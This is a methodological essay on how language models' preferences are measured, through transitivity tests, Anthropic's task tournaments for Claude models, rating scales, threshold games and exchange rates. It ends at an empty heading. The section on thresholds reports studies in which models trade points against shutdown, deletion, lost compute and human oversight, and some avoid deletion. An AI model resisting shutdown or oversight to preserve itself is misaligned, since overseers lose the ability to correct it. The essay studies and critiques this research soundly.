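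Larger models also gave less variable answers, which could help explain the rise with scale. Less variation lowers the cycle rate and raises prediction accuracy even if the underlying preferences fit a single ordering no better. The trend would be stronger evidence if each model's cycle rate were compared with a simulated rate for a perfectly ordered model with equally variable answers.

The models in that study, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2, are now several generations old. Later studies used newer models and tested assumptions that the original checks had not covered.

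### Several orderings in one model

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, from September 2026, offers another explanation for cycles. A model might have several orderings, each consistent, and use one of them each time it chooses. Suppose a model uses the orderings A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B a third of the time each. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Voting theorists have long known that groups of consistent voters can produce such cycles.

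A mixture of orderings can't explain every loop. Any one ordering agrees with at most two of the three choices in a loop, so in a mixture the three shares can add up to at most 200%. The three shares of 70% in the example at the start of this section add up to 210%. A model that behaved this way would have to judge different pairs in different ways, perhaps comparing A with B on usefulness and B with C on interest.

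The study tested seven open-weight models with between 7 and 35 billion parameters, on 50 items in each of four domains:

| Domain | Question |
|---|---|
| Jokes | Which is funnier? |
| Moral Machine (self-driving car dilemmas) | Which person should be sacrificed? |
| US cities | Which has the greater population? |
| Radioactive isotopes | Which has the longer half-life? |

None of the domains involves choosing a task. The researchers asked about all 1,225 pairs in each domain, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

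Their test of strong stochastic transitivity doesn't assume a particular curve:

1. Rank the items by their average win rate.
2. For every set of three, check whether the top item beats the bottom one at least as often as the larger of the other two shares. If not, record the shortfall.
3. Average the shortfalls over all sets of three.
4. Fit a rising curve that predicts each share from the gap in average win rates. Use it to simulate 1,000 sets of choices, and calculate the average shortfall in each.
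5. Compare the real shortfall with the simulated ones.

The test picks up inconsistent choices like those of GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Nearly every combination of model and domain failed the test. Mixing different prompts could have caused this, so the researchers repeated the test within each version of the instructions and each order of the options. The violations remained significant in every case they report.

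The size of the violations varied widely. The typical excess shortfall was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, between 1 and 3 points for Gemma 4 31B across the four domains, and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The last figure is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. With enough comparisons, any real model will fail a test of perfect transitivity, so the useful result is the size of the violations.

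These sizes only partly support the claim about scale. Gemma 4 31B had smaller violations than the older Gemma 3 12B in all four domains. Qwen 3.6 35B did better than the older Qwen 2.5 14B on jokes and populations, but its excess on the moral dilemmas was larger, at 8.6 points compared with 3.9.

Failing the test also rules out less than the study suggests. The researchers write that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. That holds when every item has the same amount of noise, but Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own variance. Suppose a poem beats debugging 95% of the time, and debugging beats a vaguely worded task 60% of the time. If the standard deviation of the vague task's utility is 4.5 times that of the others, the poem will beat it only about 78% of the time. That is 17 points below the 95% that strong stochastic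 transitivity requires, although the average utilities have one fixed order. Choices that fail the test therefore can't come from a single ordering with equal noise, but they may still come from one with unequal noise.

To test whether several orderings fit the choices better than one, the researchers built a Bradley–Terry model with up to five sets of scores. It assumes that each comparison uses one set, drawn at random according to the sets' weights, and that the outcome is either a coin toss or depends on that set's scores. The researchers summarised the weights as an effective number of orderings, which is 2 for two equally common orderings and about 1.4 for a 90–10 split.

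The estimated number of orderings ranged from 1 to 4.9. On the moral dilemmas, six of the seven models had about two or more. The exception, Gemma 4 31B, had a single ordering, by which it protected children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals. But in eight of the 28 combinations, one ordering fit best even though the same data had failed the transitivity test. Something other than multiple orderings must explain those failures, and unequal noise is an obvious candidate.

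Extra parameters always improve the fit to the data used for fitting, so the researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted them as well as a single ordering or better. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and populations. The researchers attribute the small gains to those two domains having close to one ordering, but they estimate as many as 4.9 orderings for populations, so the extra orderings may add little for some models.

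A model's choices can fit more than one ordering even if it has only one set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third out of 50 cities by population in two of its fitted orderings and 41st in the most common one. A city has only one population, so this is confusion about Denver. An ambiguous task description could have the same effect in a tournament of tasks. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several orderings from noise that is correlated between items, and that they have no independent evidence for the orderings they found. They suggest looking for such evidence in the models' written reasoning.

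If task choices do work like this, an average ranking could hide the separate orderings behind it. A model might put the water filter first 60% of the time, when it compares the tasks by usefulness, and the art installation first the other 40%. The average would show a mild preference for the filter that the model has in no single conversation. An average ranking could also mislead someone comparing two versions of a model. The study found pairs of models, such as Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B, whose overall rankings were similar even though some of their separate orderings disagreed.

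### The same model in different contexts

Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the ordering changes with the job the model is doing. Besides their experiment with countries, they had five models compare pairs of outcomes from a set of 50 involving human lives, money, animals, world events, the power of AI systems, and the model's own survival. Each model compared every pair in five contexts, which were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and having no job. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering. Each pair came up ten times in each order in each context, making 122,500 choices per model.

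The overall order was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but on average 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Rankings within a category could change a lot. For Qwen3-30B, the rankings of human-life outcomes in the two most different contexts correlated at only 0.42. The overall correlation can still be high because curing Alzheimer's ranks above nuclear war in every context. A task pool with many harmful requests would produce the same effect.

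Context affected the choices more than wording did. In the countries experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context had a significant effect in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature, which is about the rate expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in the study, was also the most sensitive to context, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least sensitive. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but one would expect the opposite pattern if preferences simply became more fixed with scale.

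The distances between outcomes' utilities changed more than their ranks did. The researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero and defined the exchange rate between two outcomes as the ratio of their utilities. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. That figure compares the highest and lowest of five noisy estimates, so it would be above 1 even if context had no effect. Rates in two contexts differed by a factor of 1.55 on average, which is probably a better guide to the effect of changing context once. The ratios also become unstable when an outcome's utility is close to zero.

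Asking the bare question, without first giving the model a job, produced the second most unusual set of rankings, after the Reddit post. Most task tournaments ask it this way, so their rankings may not carry over to a model that is halfway through a coding job.

### A ranking for one named context

A defender of tournaments can accept all of this and make a narrower claim, that a ranking can be valid for one model, with one system prompt, one way of asking and one kind of job, even if another context would produce a different ranking. Trhlik and colleagues recommend limiting conclusions to the contexts tested. The narrower claim is also consistent with the reversal that other researchers found when a model played an evil character, and it still allows two versions of a model to be compared in the same context.

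*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* found violations even with the instructions and the order of options held fixed, so specifying the context doesn't resolve them. A single ordering is then defensible only if the violations are small. An average shortfall of one or two percentage points hardly affects which tasks rank near the top and bottom. A shortfall of nine points could make the distances between tasks unreliable, and perhaps also the order of the closely ranked tasks in the middle. Results for jokes and half-lives don't show which shortfall is typical of task choices in a frontier model.

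A 40-task round robin takes only 1,560 queries and is enough to count circular triads, predict held-out pairs and calculate the average shortfall. Repeating it in a second context, such as inside a coding session, takes another 1,560. If the broad order holds but the distances between scores do not, the experimenter can publish the tasks in a few tiers and leave out the scores.

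## What tournaments have found about frontier models

In April 2026 Anthropic published a tournament for Claude Mythos Preview. The ranking has a clear bottom, a recognisable top and a long middle that is hard to interpret. Anthropic also reported which task properties are associated with a high score, and how much rewording the question changed the ranking. Those results can be used to test some explanations for the model's choices.

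### How Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview tournament

A language model wrote the 3,600 tasks, and Anthropic then filtered them for realism. Of these, 3,170 are based on clusters of real conversations from Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for analysing how people use Claude. They cover coding, writing, analysis, questions and creative work. The other 430 cover unusual topics, including harmful requests about hacking, privacy or dangerous substances, and "high-agency" tasks, which let the model explore a subject of its own choosing.

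The model had to complete the task it preferred in each pair, and 50 Swiss rounds produced an Elo score for every task. A language model judge then scored each task separately on seven dimensions, including harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. On the difficulty scale, 0 is a lookup with a one-word answer and 10 is a research-level problem. Three older models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, also went through the tournament.

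### Which tasks came top and bottom

All four models ranked harmful requests last, and mostly the same kinds: revenge, harassment, sabotage and hacking. In one of Mythos Preview's lowest-rated tasks, a car dealership employee wants to wreck a customer's car and make the damage look like a mechanical failure. In another, an office worker wants to use leftover admin access to sabotage a colleague.

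The highest-rated tasks are more varied. In one, a pet owner wants help understanding an elderly dog's abnormal blood results before calling the vet back. In another, an employee at a drug company has evidence that an executive is underreporting trial data, and fears that exposing it would put about 340 colleagues out of work. In a third, a user asks the model to describe, in the first person, its closest equivalent to having a word on the tip of the tongue.

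The models differed more in the tasks they ranked highest. Haiku 4.5 leaned towards technical work such as debugging and mathematical proofs, while Mythos Preview leaned towards philosophical and futuristic creative projects. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

The agreement at the bottom of the rankings is the least surprising result, because Anthropic acknowledges in its card for Claude Opus 4.8 that it directly trains for harm aversion. A model that has only learned to refuse sabotage would produce the same ranking as one that dislikes sabotage in some fuller sense. The order among the harmful tasks is doubtful because Swiss rounds mostly pair these tasks with each other, a model will often refuse both, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it scored refusals.

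The exact top 20 is uncertain too. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 points, the tasks ranked 20th and 60th are about 80 points apart. With 50 comparisons each, the margin of error on the gap between two tasks is about 136 points, so those two could easily swap places in a second run. Themes that recur across the top 20 are safer to report than individual tasks.

### What predicts a high score

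Anthropic found that ratings of a task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty were the strongest predictors of its score. Of the four models, Mythos Preview had the highest correlation between score and difficulty. It was also the only one with a statistically significant positive correlation between score and agency.

The correlation with difficulty seemed to rise with model capability, but four models are very few for a trend. Even if capability made no difference, the four correlations would match the order of capability by chance one time in 24.

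The correlation with difficulty may also come from another property, such as complexity, which correlates with difficulty at 0.83. Suppose a model chooses tasks based only on complexity, and complexity correlates with its scores at 0.4. Difficulty would then correlate with the scores at about 0.33 (0.83 × 0.4), even though it doesn't affect the choices. Adding more tasks wouldn't solve this problem, because a correlation of 0.33 across 3,600 tasks is already far larger than chance would produce.

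A regression that includes both difficulty and complexity can separate them in principle, since about 31% of the variation in difficulty is unrelated to complexity, but the results depend on the judge's labels. If the judge scores difficulty more reliably than complexity, the regression will attribute some of complexity's effect to difficulty. A judge that finds a task impressive might also score it higher on difficulty, novelty and complexity, which would make the three properties look more alike than they are. Anthropic cautiously describes the result as a preference for substantive tasks over trivial ones, which doesn't require deciding between the three.

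### Why the model chose to invent languages

Requests to construct a language or an imaginary world were among the top tasks for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but not for the older models. Because this looked odd, Anthropic ran follow-up tests with altered versions of the tasks. Mythos Preview liked constructing new systems of music, mathematics or ecology as much as constructing new languages. It found the task much less appealing when it only had to make a simple vocabulary list.

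The first change replaced the subject but kept the kind of work, which shows that the model was not drawn to languages in particular. The second change is harder to interpret because a vocabulary list is easier, shorter and less inventive than a whole language. Anthropic concludes that the preference follows complexity and novelty, but the tests don't show how much each contributes.

The model's written reasoning is consistent with this. It often dismissed practical tasks as redundant, at one point because "excellent resources already exist" from the World Health Organization and Engineers Without Borders. That reasoning may explain why the model chose as it did, or it may only be a plausible justification. The tests with altered tasks are better evidence because they don't rely on the model's explanation.

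### What changed when Anthropic reworded the question

Anthropic reran the tournament with five alternatives to its standard message:

| Framing | What changed |
|---|---|
| Casual | A looser paraphrase, and the model doesn't have to do the task |
| Shared queue | Other agents will complete the tasks that the model leaves |
| Most enjoyable | The model completes the task that seems most enjoyable |
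| Most engaging | The model completes the task that seems most engaging |
| Most helpful | The model completes the task that seems most helpful |

Correlations between the rankings were between 0.73 and 0.89, excluding the "most helpful" version, whose ranking had a correlation of only 0.48 with the standard one.

In the standard version, the task that the model rejects goes undone, so a model might pick the pet owner's request because it doesn't want to abandon someone in trouble. The shared queue removes that reason because other agents handle the rejected tasks. The ranking stayed broadly the same, so concern about abandoned tasks probably isn't the main influence on it. The casual version is less useful as a test because it both changed the tone and removed the work, so either change could have explained a large shift in the ranking.

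Anthropic concludes from the 0.48 correlation that what the model wants to do differs from what it considers most helpful. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gap. Two of the rankings correlated at 0.89, so the tournament seems to measure a task's position fairly reliably. The helpfulness ranking would have to be about three-quarters noise for noise alone to lower the correlation to 0.48.

This result is evidence against the simple explanation that the model treats "which would you like to do?" as another way of asking "which is more helpful?". It doesn't establish that the model wants anything, because the two rankings would also diverge if the model had a habit of picking the task that allows a more interesting reply, or if it were playing a character who likes philosophy. The high correlations between the other framings might only show that the model understands them as the same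 question, since "most enjoyable" and "most engaging" mean nearly the same thing.

Harmful tasks make all of these correlations harder to interpret, because they will probably be near the bottom of any ranking. Suppose they make up a tenth of the pool and score 400 points below the rest under two different framings. Within each group, suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 100 points and are uncorrelated between the two framings. Across the whole pool, the scores would still correlate at 0.59.

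On the same assumptions, correlations of 0.73 and 0.89 for the whole pool would mean 0.34 and 0.73 within the groups. A correlation of 0.48 would mean −0.27, so the model would tend to choose harmless tasks less often the more helpful it considered them. The real figures depend on how far apart the groups are. Correlations for the harmless tasks alone would show much better whether the wording matters, but Anthropic doesn't report them.

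### From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Mythos Preview

Unlike the 2026 series, Anthropic's May 2025 tournament for Claude Opus 4 ran for 75 rounds and included opt-out options. Anthropic's descriptions of the 2026 tournaments mention no such options, so the 2026 scores seem to have no meaningful zero.

The least preferred tasks also differ between the two years. In 2025 they included engineering a lethal virus and synthesising an opioid. In 2026 they were mostly about grudges against colleagues, neighbours and former partners. The 2026 pool was filtered for realism, and a plan to sabotage a coworker may pass that filter more easily than a plan to start an epidemic. The change therefore doesn't show that newer models object more to petty revenge than to biological weapons.

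A low-cost water filter was among Opus 4's favourite tasks, whereas Mythos Preview turned one down in favour of an art installation. These results are hard to compare because Opus 4 ranked the filter in a different pool of tasks, and the Mythos Preview result is a single comparison. An experimenter would have to run both models on the same tasks to find out whether their tastes differ.

### Changing one property at a time

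In May 2026 Anthropic added a second test to the tournament for Claude Opus 4.8 to deal more directly with correlated properties. Anthropic took 50 of the 3,600 tasks and rewrote each one several times, varying a single property, such as harm, difficulty or the user's apparent competence, and keeping the rest constant. It then compared every version with a fixed set of reference tasks to calculate a preference slope, the average change in win rate for each extra point of the property.

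This design supports causal claims that the tournament can't, provided the rewriting changes only the intended attribute. Making a task harder without making it more complex is difficult, and the two versions may still differ in unintended ways. The slopes also depend on only 50 original tasks, which Anthropic accounted for by calculating its margins of error from differences between families of rewritten tasks.

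A slope can hide a preference that rises and then falls. Suppose a model's win rate is 40% for the easiest version of a task, then 60%, 70%, 60% and 40% as the versions get harder. The slope is zero, although the model responds to difficulty. Testing only the three easiest versions would give a slope of +15 percentage points per level, and testing only the three hardest would give −15.

Anthropic found this kind of curve for difficulty in every model it tested. The same model can therefore show a positive correlation when the pool has many easy tasks and a negative one when it has many hard tasks. This is a reason not to compare April's correlations directly with May's slopes.

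Opus 4.8 was averse to difficulty overall. Its preference peaked at a lower difficulty than other models' and then fell fastest. Opus 4.7 was also averse to difficulty, but less so. The models took the same test, so a change of method can't explain the difference between them. This difference also undermines April's suggestion that the preference for difficulty grows with capability, since Opus 4.8 is more capable than Opus 4.7.

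Opus 4.8 also had the weakest preference for generativity (inventing rather than reproducing existing knowledge) and for outcome agency (freedom to decide what the result will be). Its top tasks were nearly all technical. In one, a developer can't work out why a program lets malformed lines through on some days and not others. In another, a student whose supervisor is away needs a full answer to a graph colouring problem. The second sounds hard, but a model with an aversion to difficulty can still like a few hard problems, and the top 20 tasks are only about 0.6% of the pool.

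### The later models

Anthropic used both tests again for Claude Opus 5 in July, with a pool of 3,640 tasks, and Anthropic did the same for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. Claude Fable 5.1 is the same network as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The cards summarise each model's 20 highest-rated tasks as follows:

| Model | Themes among the top 20 tasks |
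|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | AI alignment and introspection; hard debugging and proofs; urgent creative and technical work |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Urgent debugging; mathematics and statistics; technical explanations |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Everyday "rescue" tasks; urgent debugging; ethical dilemmas |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stories, imaginary worlds and languages; urgent mathematical and technical work; AI alignment and introspection |
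| Claude Opus 5 | Mathematics and stories with tight constraints; invented languages; AI alignment and self-reports |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | AI alignment and introspection; urgent mathematics and statistics; urgent creative and personal help |

Some of the themes in this table depend on very few tasks. Opus 5's interest in AI alignment and introspection, for example, shows up in three tasks out of 20, compared with none for Opus 4.8. A few tasks moving up by several dozen places could account for that difference. The tests that vary one property at a time give firmer evidence of how the models differ.

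Mythos 5 clearly preferred the hardest versions of tasks to the easiest, while Opus 5 showed no clear preference between them. Mythos 5.1 slightly preferred harder tasks but avoided the very hardest more than Mythos 5 did. The models' preference for difficulty has gone up and down since April.

Results for generativity and outcome agency were more consistent. Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 all favoured both, and their preference for invention kept rising up to the top of the scale. Anthropic considers generativity further from what it trains than harm avoidance, where the desirable direction is obvious. If so, the preference for generativity is more informative than another low score for sabotage, because training explains it less directly. Training might still have produced it indirectly, for instance by rewarding original answers.

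Mythos 5.1 had a marked preference for higher-stakes tasks, about as strong as Sonnet 5's and stronger than Mythos 5's or Opus 5's. It also slightly preferred tasks with method agency, which is freedom over how to do a task when the result stays the same. Anthropic distinguishes this from a second kind of agency, but the April judge gave each task a single agency score. Mythos Preview's earlier positive correlation with agency could therefore reflect either kind, or just the tasks that offered a free choice of topic.

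The larger pool also has 40 extra tasks, which would hardly affect the ratings. Even if all 40 were rated 400 points below the others, the average of the original tasks would rise by only about four points. But the extra tasks could in theory take every place in the top 20, and Anthropic doesn't say what they are. Its September table also repeats April's description of Mythos Preview's top tasks word for word, so that entry probably comes from the older pool.

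Rerunning every model after a change avoids these doubts. Anthropic did so in July for its separate test of whether models would trade helpfulness for changes to their own circumstances. After finding a flaw in the prompt, it reran all the models with a corrected one and warned that the new results weren't comparable with those in earlier cards.

### How to compare two models

A fair comparison of two models uses the same tasks, wording and settings for both, including whether they reason before choosing. Even then, raw Elo scores are a poor way to compare them, because the spread of the scores depends on how consistently each model chooses. A rank correlation avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the tasks.

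Anthropic reports a rank agreement of 0.88 between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, and 0.78 between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 200 points, two runs of the same model would correlate at about 0.94, which is the ceiling for agreement between models. Opus 5 would then be nearly as similar to Mythos 5 as to itself on a second run, and clearly different from Opus 4.8.

The harmful tasks raise the agreement between models just as they raise it between wordings. Of the 50 tasks that Opus 5 most avoided, at least 80% were in the bottom tenth for every other model tested, compared with about 10% expected by chance. But the bottom tenth is 364 tasks, which may be enough to hold nearly all the harmful requests in the pool. The models could therefore all rank these requests near the bottom but in different orders.

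A second rank correlation for the harmless tasks alone would help, as would a list of the tasks whose positions differ more between models than between two runs of one model. Two models with a high overall correlation can still disagree sharply about one kind of work, such as long debugging jobs, and that disagreement could matter more to a customer than the overall correlation.

### Other developers and independent tests

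It is unclear whether OpenAI or Google publishes a comparable series of task tournaments, but independent researchers have tested their models. Wang and colleagues used the same questions and professional tasks for 20 models from ten providers, so their results can support comparisons between companies. These results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's rankings, which come from different tasks and a different prompt.

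Independent tests matter here because Anthropic chooses the tasks, wording and judge for its own tests, runs them on its own models, and decides which results to publish. The cards contain summaries and a few examples but not the full list of tasks with their scores, so outsiders can't use them to recalculate the correlations with the harmful requests excluded, or to check the judge's labels. If a version of Claude wrote the tasks, the pool might also favour the kinds of request that Claude readily generates. Publishing even a few hundred tasks with every recorded choice would let other researchers test these possibilities.

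### Why a single frontier ranking would mislead

Anyone with rankings for several models might want to average them into one list of the tasks that frontier models prefer. The average can describe a preference that none of the models has. Suppose that one model ranks four tasks from hardest to easiest and another ranks them from easiest to hardest:

| Task | Rank for the first model | Rank for the second model | Average rank |
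|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Debug a script | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Summarise a meeting | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Alphabetise a list | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

The averages suggest that the models don't care about difficulty, although both have a strong preference. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 differ in this way, but less completely. Averaging Elo scores instead of ranks would distort the results further, because the average would mostly follow the model with more widely spaced scores.

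A pooled ranking should therefore show how widely each task's rank varies between models, beside its average rank, and how many of the models come from one company. Claude models share much of their training, so ten of them don't provide ten independent measurements of what frontier models prefer. Anthropic finds it unsurprising that its recent models give similar results on its welfare tests, and suggests that relatively stable documents, such as the constitution that sets out the values it wants Claude to have, may be part of the reason. Sabotage would come last in a pooled list of Claude models almost regardless of how the experimenter combined them, but the position of a task involving a theorem or a poem would depend on which models were included.

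## Comparing the ranking with rating scales, thresholds and exchange rates

A tournament can place proving a theorem above alphabetising a list without showing whether the model would gladly do both or would rather do neither. Researchers use three other kinds of question that might fill this gap. Here they are adapted to tasks:

| Measure | Sample question | What it adds to an order |
|---|---|---|
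| Rating | "How much would you like to alphabetise this list, from 1 (strongly dislike) to 10 (strongly like)?" | A zero point, between liking and disliking |
| Threshold | "Choose 1, 2 or 3 and receive that many points. If you choose 3, you must also alphabetise 40 words." The number of words then rises. | Intensity: how much of a task the model accepts before it gives up a point |
| Exchange rate | "How many lists would you alphabetise in return for writing one poem?" | A price |

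### Ratings

Suppose two imaginary models make identical choices in a tournament of five tasks, and then rate each task from 1 to 10.

| Task | Tournament score (both models) | Model P's rating | Model Q's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a poem | 1700 | 8 | 4 |
| Explain a blood test | 1610 | 8 | 4 |
| Plan a week of meals | 1550 | 8 | 4 |
| Debug a script | 1530 | 7 | 3 |
| Alphabetise a list | 1110 | 2 | 1 |

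The tournament separates the three tasks that Model P rates 8. Model P chooses the poem over the blood test 63% of the time and over the meal plan 70% of the time, but its ratings show neither preference. The ratings, unlike the tournament, suggest that Model P likes four of the tasks and Model Q likes none of them. An opt-out option could also reveal this difference, and *Social Priors* uses one to set its zero point.

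The ratings also get the distances between tasks wrong. Model P rates the meal plan one point higher than debugging, although it chooses the meal plan over debugging only 53% of the time. It gives the poem and the meal plan the same rating, although the gap between them is larger.

This bunching partly comes from rounding. If a model answers 8 in 60% of runs and 9 in the other 40%, its average is 8.4, which separates the task from one that always gets an 8. The experimenter can find the average by asking each question 20 times, or calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each number. Neither method helps if the model gives every task an 8 every time.

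A model's use of the scale can also drift. A model may rate debugging 8 in a fresh conversation but 6 just after rating a task it likes better. A new version of the model may give 9s where the old one gave 7s, either because it likes the tasks more or because it uses the scale more generously. Including the same few reference tasks in every set of ratings would at least reveal a general shift.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) compared the two methods by having a language model judge qualities of options, such as how private an action is or how floral a wine is. Judging pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model gave consistently better ratings than asking for one score per option. They report this in a footnote without figures, and the task didn't involve the model's own preferences.

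The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) compares ratings with pairwise choices more directly. The researchers showed models transcripts of conversations, formatted as if the model had taken part. They asked how happy each conversation had made the model, from 1 ("very unhappy") through 4 ("neither happy nor unhappy") to 7 ("very happy"). They also asked which of two conversations had made it "more happy / less sad". Williams's *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reports that the two measures correlated at 0.47 on average across 42 models and agreed more closely in larger models.

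A correlation of 0.47 is modest for two questions about the same feeling, but noise could be part of the reason. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.5 and the comparisons 0.9, the two would correlate at only √(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.67, even if they measured exactly the same thing.

The closer agreement in larger models is harder to interpret. Williams argues that tests like these don't adequately distinguish pleasant and unpleasant states from preferences, value judgements and role-play. A larger model might give matching answers because it is better at predicting how happy an assistant ought to sound after each conversation. The same doubt applies to Model P's ratings of 8, which put four tasks on the "like" side of the scale. A model trained to be agreeable might put almost any harmless task there.

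### Thresholds

A threshold measures how much of something a model will put up with before it gives up something else. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, took the idea from research on animals, which may put up with uncomfortable temperatures for better food. Their version is a game:

1. Tell the model to choose 1, 2 or 3, and that it will receive that many points. Its goal is to maximise its points.
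2. Add that choosing 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain", at level 1 on a scale from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst imaginable).
3. Ask 50 times, and record how often the model chooses 3.
4. Raise the level by one and ask again, up to level 10.
5. Fit a curve to the results and find the level at which the model would choose 3 half the time.

The curve in step 5 is a logistic one:

P(chooses 3) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

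where x is the level of pain, and the switch point is −a/b. If a is 6 and b is −1.5, the switch point is 4. The model takes the points 82% of the time at level 3 and 18% at level 5. But if a is 1 and b is −0.25, the switch point is also 4, and the share only falls from 56% to 44% between the same two levels. The slope therefore belongs beside the switch point in any report, because a model that hardly responds to the cost can have the same switch point as one that responds sharply.

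All nine models always took the points when no pain came with them, so they could follow the basic game. Option 1 is a further check because it gives fewer points than option 2 and avoids no more pain. Llama 3.1 8B often chose option 1, which suggests that it had trouble with the full game.

Four of the nine models made a clear trade-off in at least one version of the game, taking the points when the pain or pleasure was mild and giving them up when it was intense. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this for pain but never gave up points for pleasure.

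Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 instead avoided pain at every level, however mild, so their results don't measure how strongly they avoid it. Keeling and colleagues suggest that safety training taught Gemini to avoid anything involving pain, and that PaLM 2's built-in controls against toxic text may have had a similar effect. Models that follow such a rule could still have a graded preference that the game would not detect.

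Refusals cause a similar problem. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in about three quarters of runs when the prompt threatened "extremely intense" pain. In one reply it wrote that it would not "engage with or encourage acts involving self-harm or pain". Keeling and colleagues counted a refusal as turning down the points, so an objection to the game looks the same as an aversion to the pain.

They also ran the game with the pain described in words instead of numbers, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". Cohere's Command R+ gave up the points as the pain grew worse but took them again at "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused far less often at "excruciating" than at "extremely intense". Both models may have taken "extremely intense" to be worse than "excruciating". A small tournament in which the models choose the worse of two pain descriptions would reveal this before the main experiment.

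### Thresholds for shutdown, deletion and free time

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, kept the game but replaced pain with five consequences that could plausibly matter to an AI system: reduced computing power, lost capabilities, shutdown, deletion and human oversight. In a sixth version, choosing 2 brought free time. They tested eight models and collected 50 answers at each of 11 levels. Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, they classed 5 (10.4%) as showing a coherent trade-off and 26 (54.2%) as showing none.

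The 10.4% probably understates how orderly the answers were. Answers counted as coherent only if the share of points taken moved in one direction at every step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always taking the points to never taking them as the capability restriction grew, but the researchers classed this as a weak trade-off because the change was uneven. With 50 answers per level, chance alone will sometimes put one level slightly out of order.

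A result of "no trade-off" is also ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.1 almost always took the points unless there was some chance of deletion. It may not mind the other consequences, or it may be obeying the instruction to maximise points. The game measures how bad a consequence must be before it outweighs an instruction, so a model with strong dislikes could still show no trade-off if it puts instructions first.

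The scale may also end before the model switches. For reduced computing power, GPT-5's fitted switch point was 16.4, on a scale where 10 means the worst reduction imaginable. According to the fitted curve, GPT-5 still took the points about 93% of the time at level 10. The figure 16.4 therefore has no meaning beyond indicating that the switch point, if there is one, is above 10.

A prompt's wording can also be wrong. The prompt about losing capabilities describes 0 as "no shutdown time" and 10 as "the longest shutdown imaginable", apparently copied from the shutdown prompt. This prompt produced the only combination in the top class, a smooth and large trade-off by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

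A model might also avoid a consequence only because it would earn fewer points later. To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that it was the final round. GPT-5's response to capability restriction was no longer statistically significant, which they read as partial support for this explanation. But the slope moved only from −0.20 to −0.16, and they collected 10 answers per level instead of 50, which could by itself explain the lost significance. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved almost the same in both versions.

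Tasks would suit this method better than shutdown or pain. The scale has real units, since a list of 40 words is twice as long as a list of 20. The experimenter can also make the model do the task. The points remain a weakness, because nobody knows how much a model values a point.

### Exchange rates

An exchange rate is the amount of one thing that is worth a given amount of another. The experimenter can ask the model for it directly or calculate it from a tournament that has a zero point.

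Suppose "Do nothing" scores 0, debugging a script 0.5 and writing a poem 2.0. If scores add up across tasks, one poem is worth four debugging jobs. An experimenter who gave two models sequences of tasks found that the scores don't simply add up.

The calculated exchange rate is also very sensitive to the score of "Do nothing", which is used as the zero point. If the true score of "Do nothing" is 0.3 lower than estimated, the other two scores become 0.8 and 2.3, and the exchange rate falls to 2.9. If it is 0.3 higher, they become 0.2 and 1.7, and the rate rises to 8.5. The gap between the poem and debugging is 1.5 in every case, so an error that makes the exchange rate nearly useless doesn't change the order of the tasks or the distances between them.

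The exchange rates that Trhlik and colleagues calculated in five contexts are unstable in this way. For one in twenty pairs of outcomes, the highest rate was at least 38 times the lowest. The price of a human life in money changed by a median factor of 1.89. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates changed the most, by a median factor of 3.68, and Llama 3.1 8B's changed the least, by a median factor of 1.69.

Asking directly avoids the calculation but gives the model a harder question. It has to produce a number with no natural upper limit, and it may object to valuing one thing in terms of another. An answer of zero is especially hard to interpret because it could mean that the model wouldn't do any of the work, places no value on the reward, or rejects the trade.

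Two easy checks test whether a model's exchange rates are consistent. The first is to ask the question in reverse. If a model would alphabetise four lists for one poem, it should accept about a quarter of a poem for one list. The second is to compare rates across three tasks. If a poem is worth two summaries and a summary is worth three lists, a poem should be worth about six lists. A model whose answers fail both checks doesn't have a stable exchange rate, even if each answer looks precise.

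### The same outcomes in five formats

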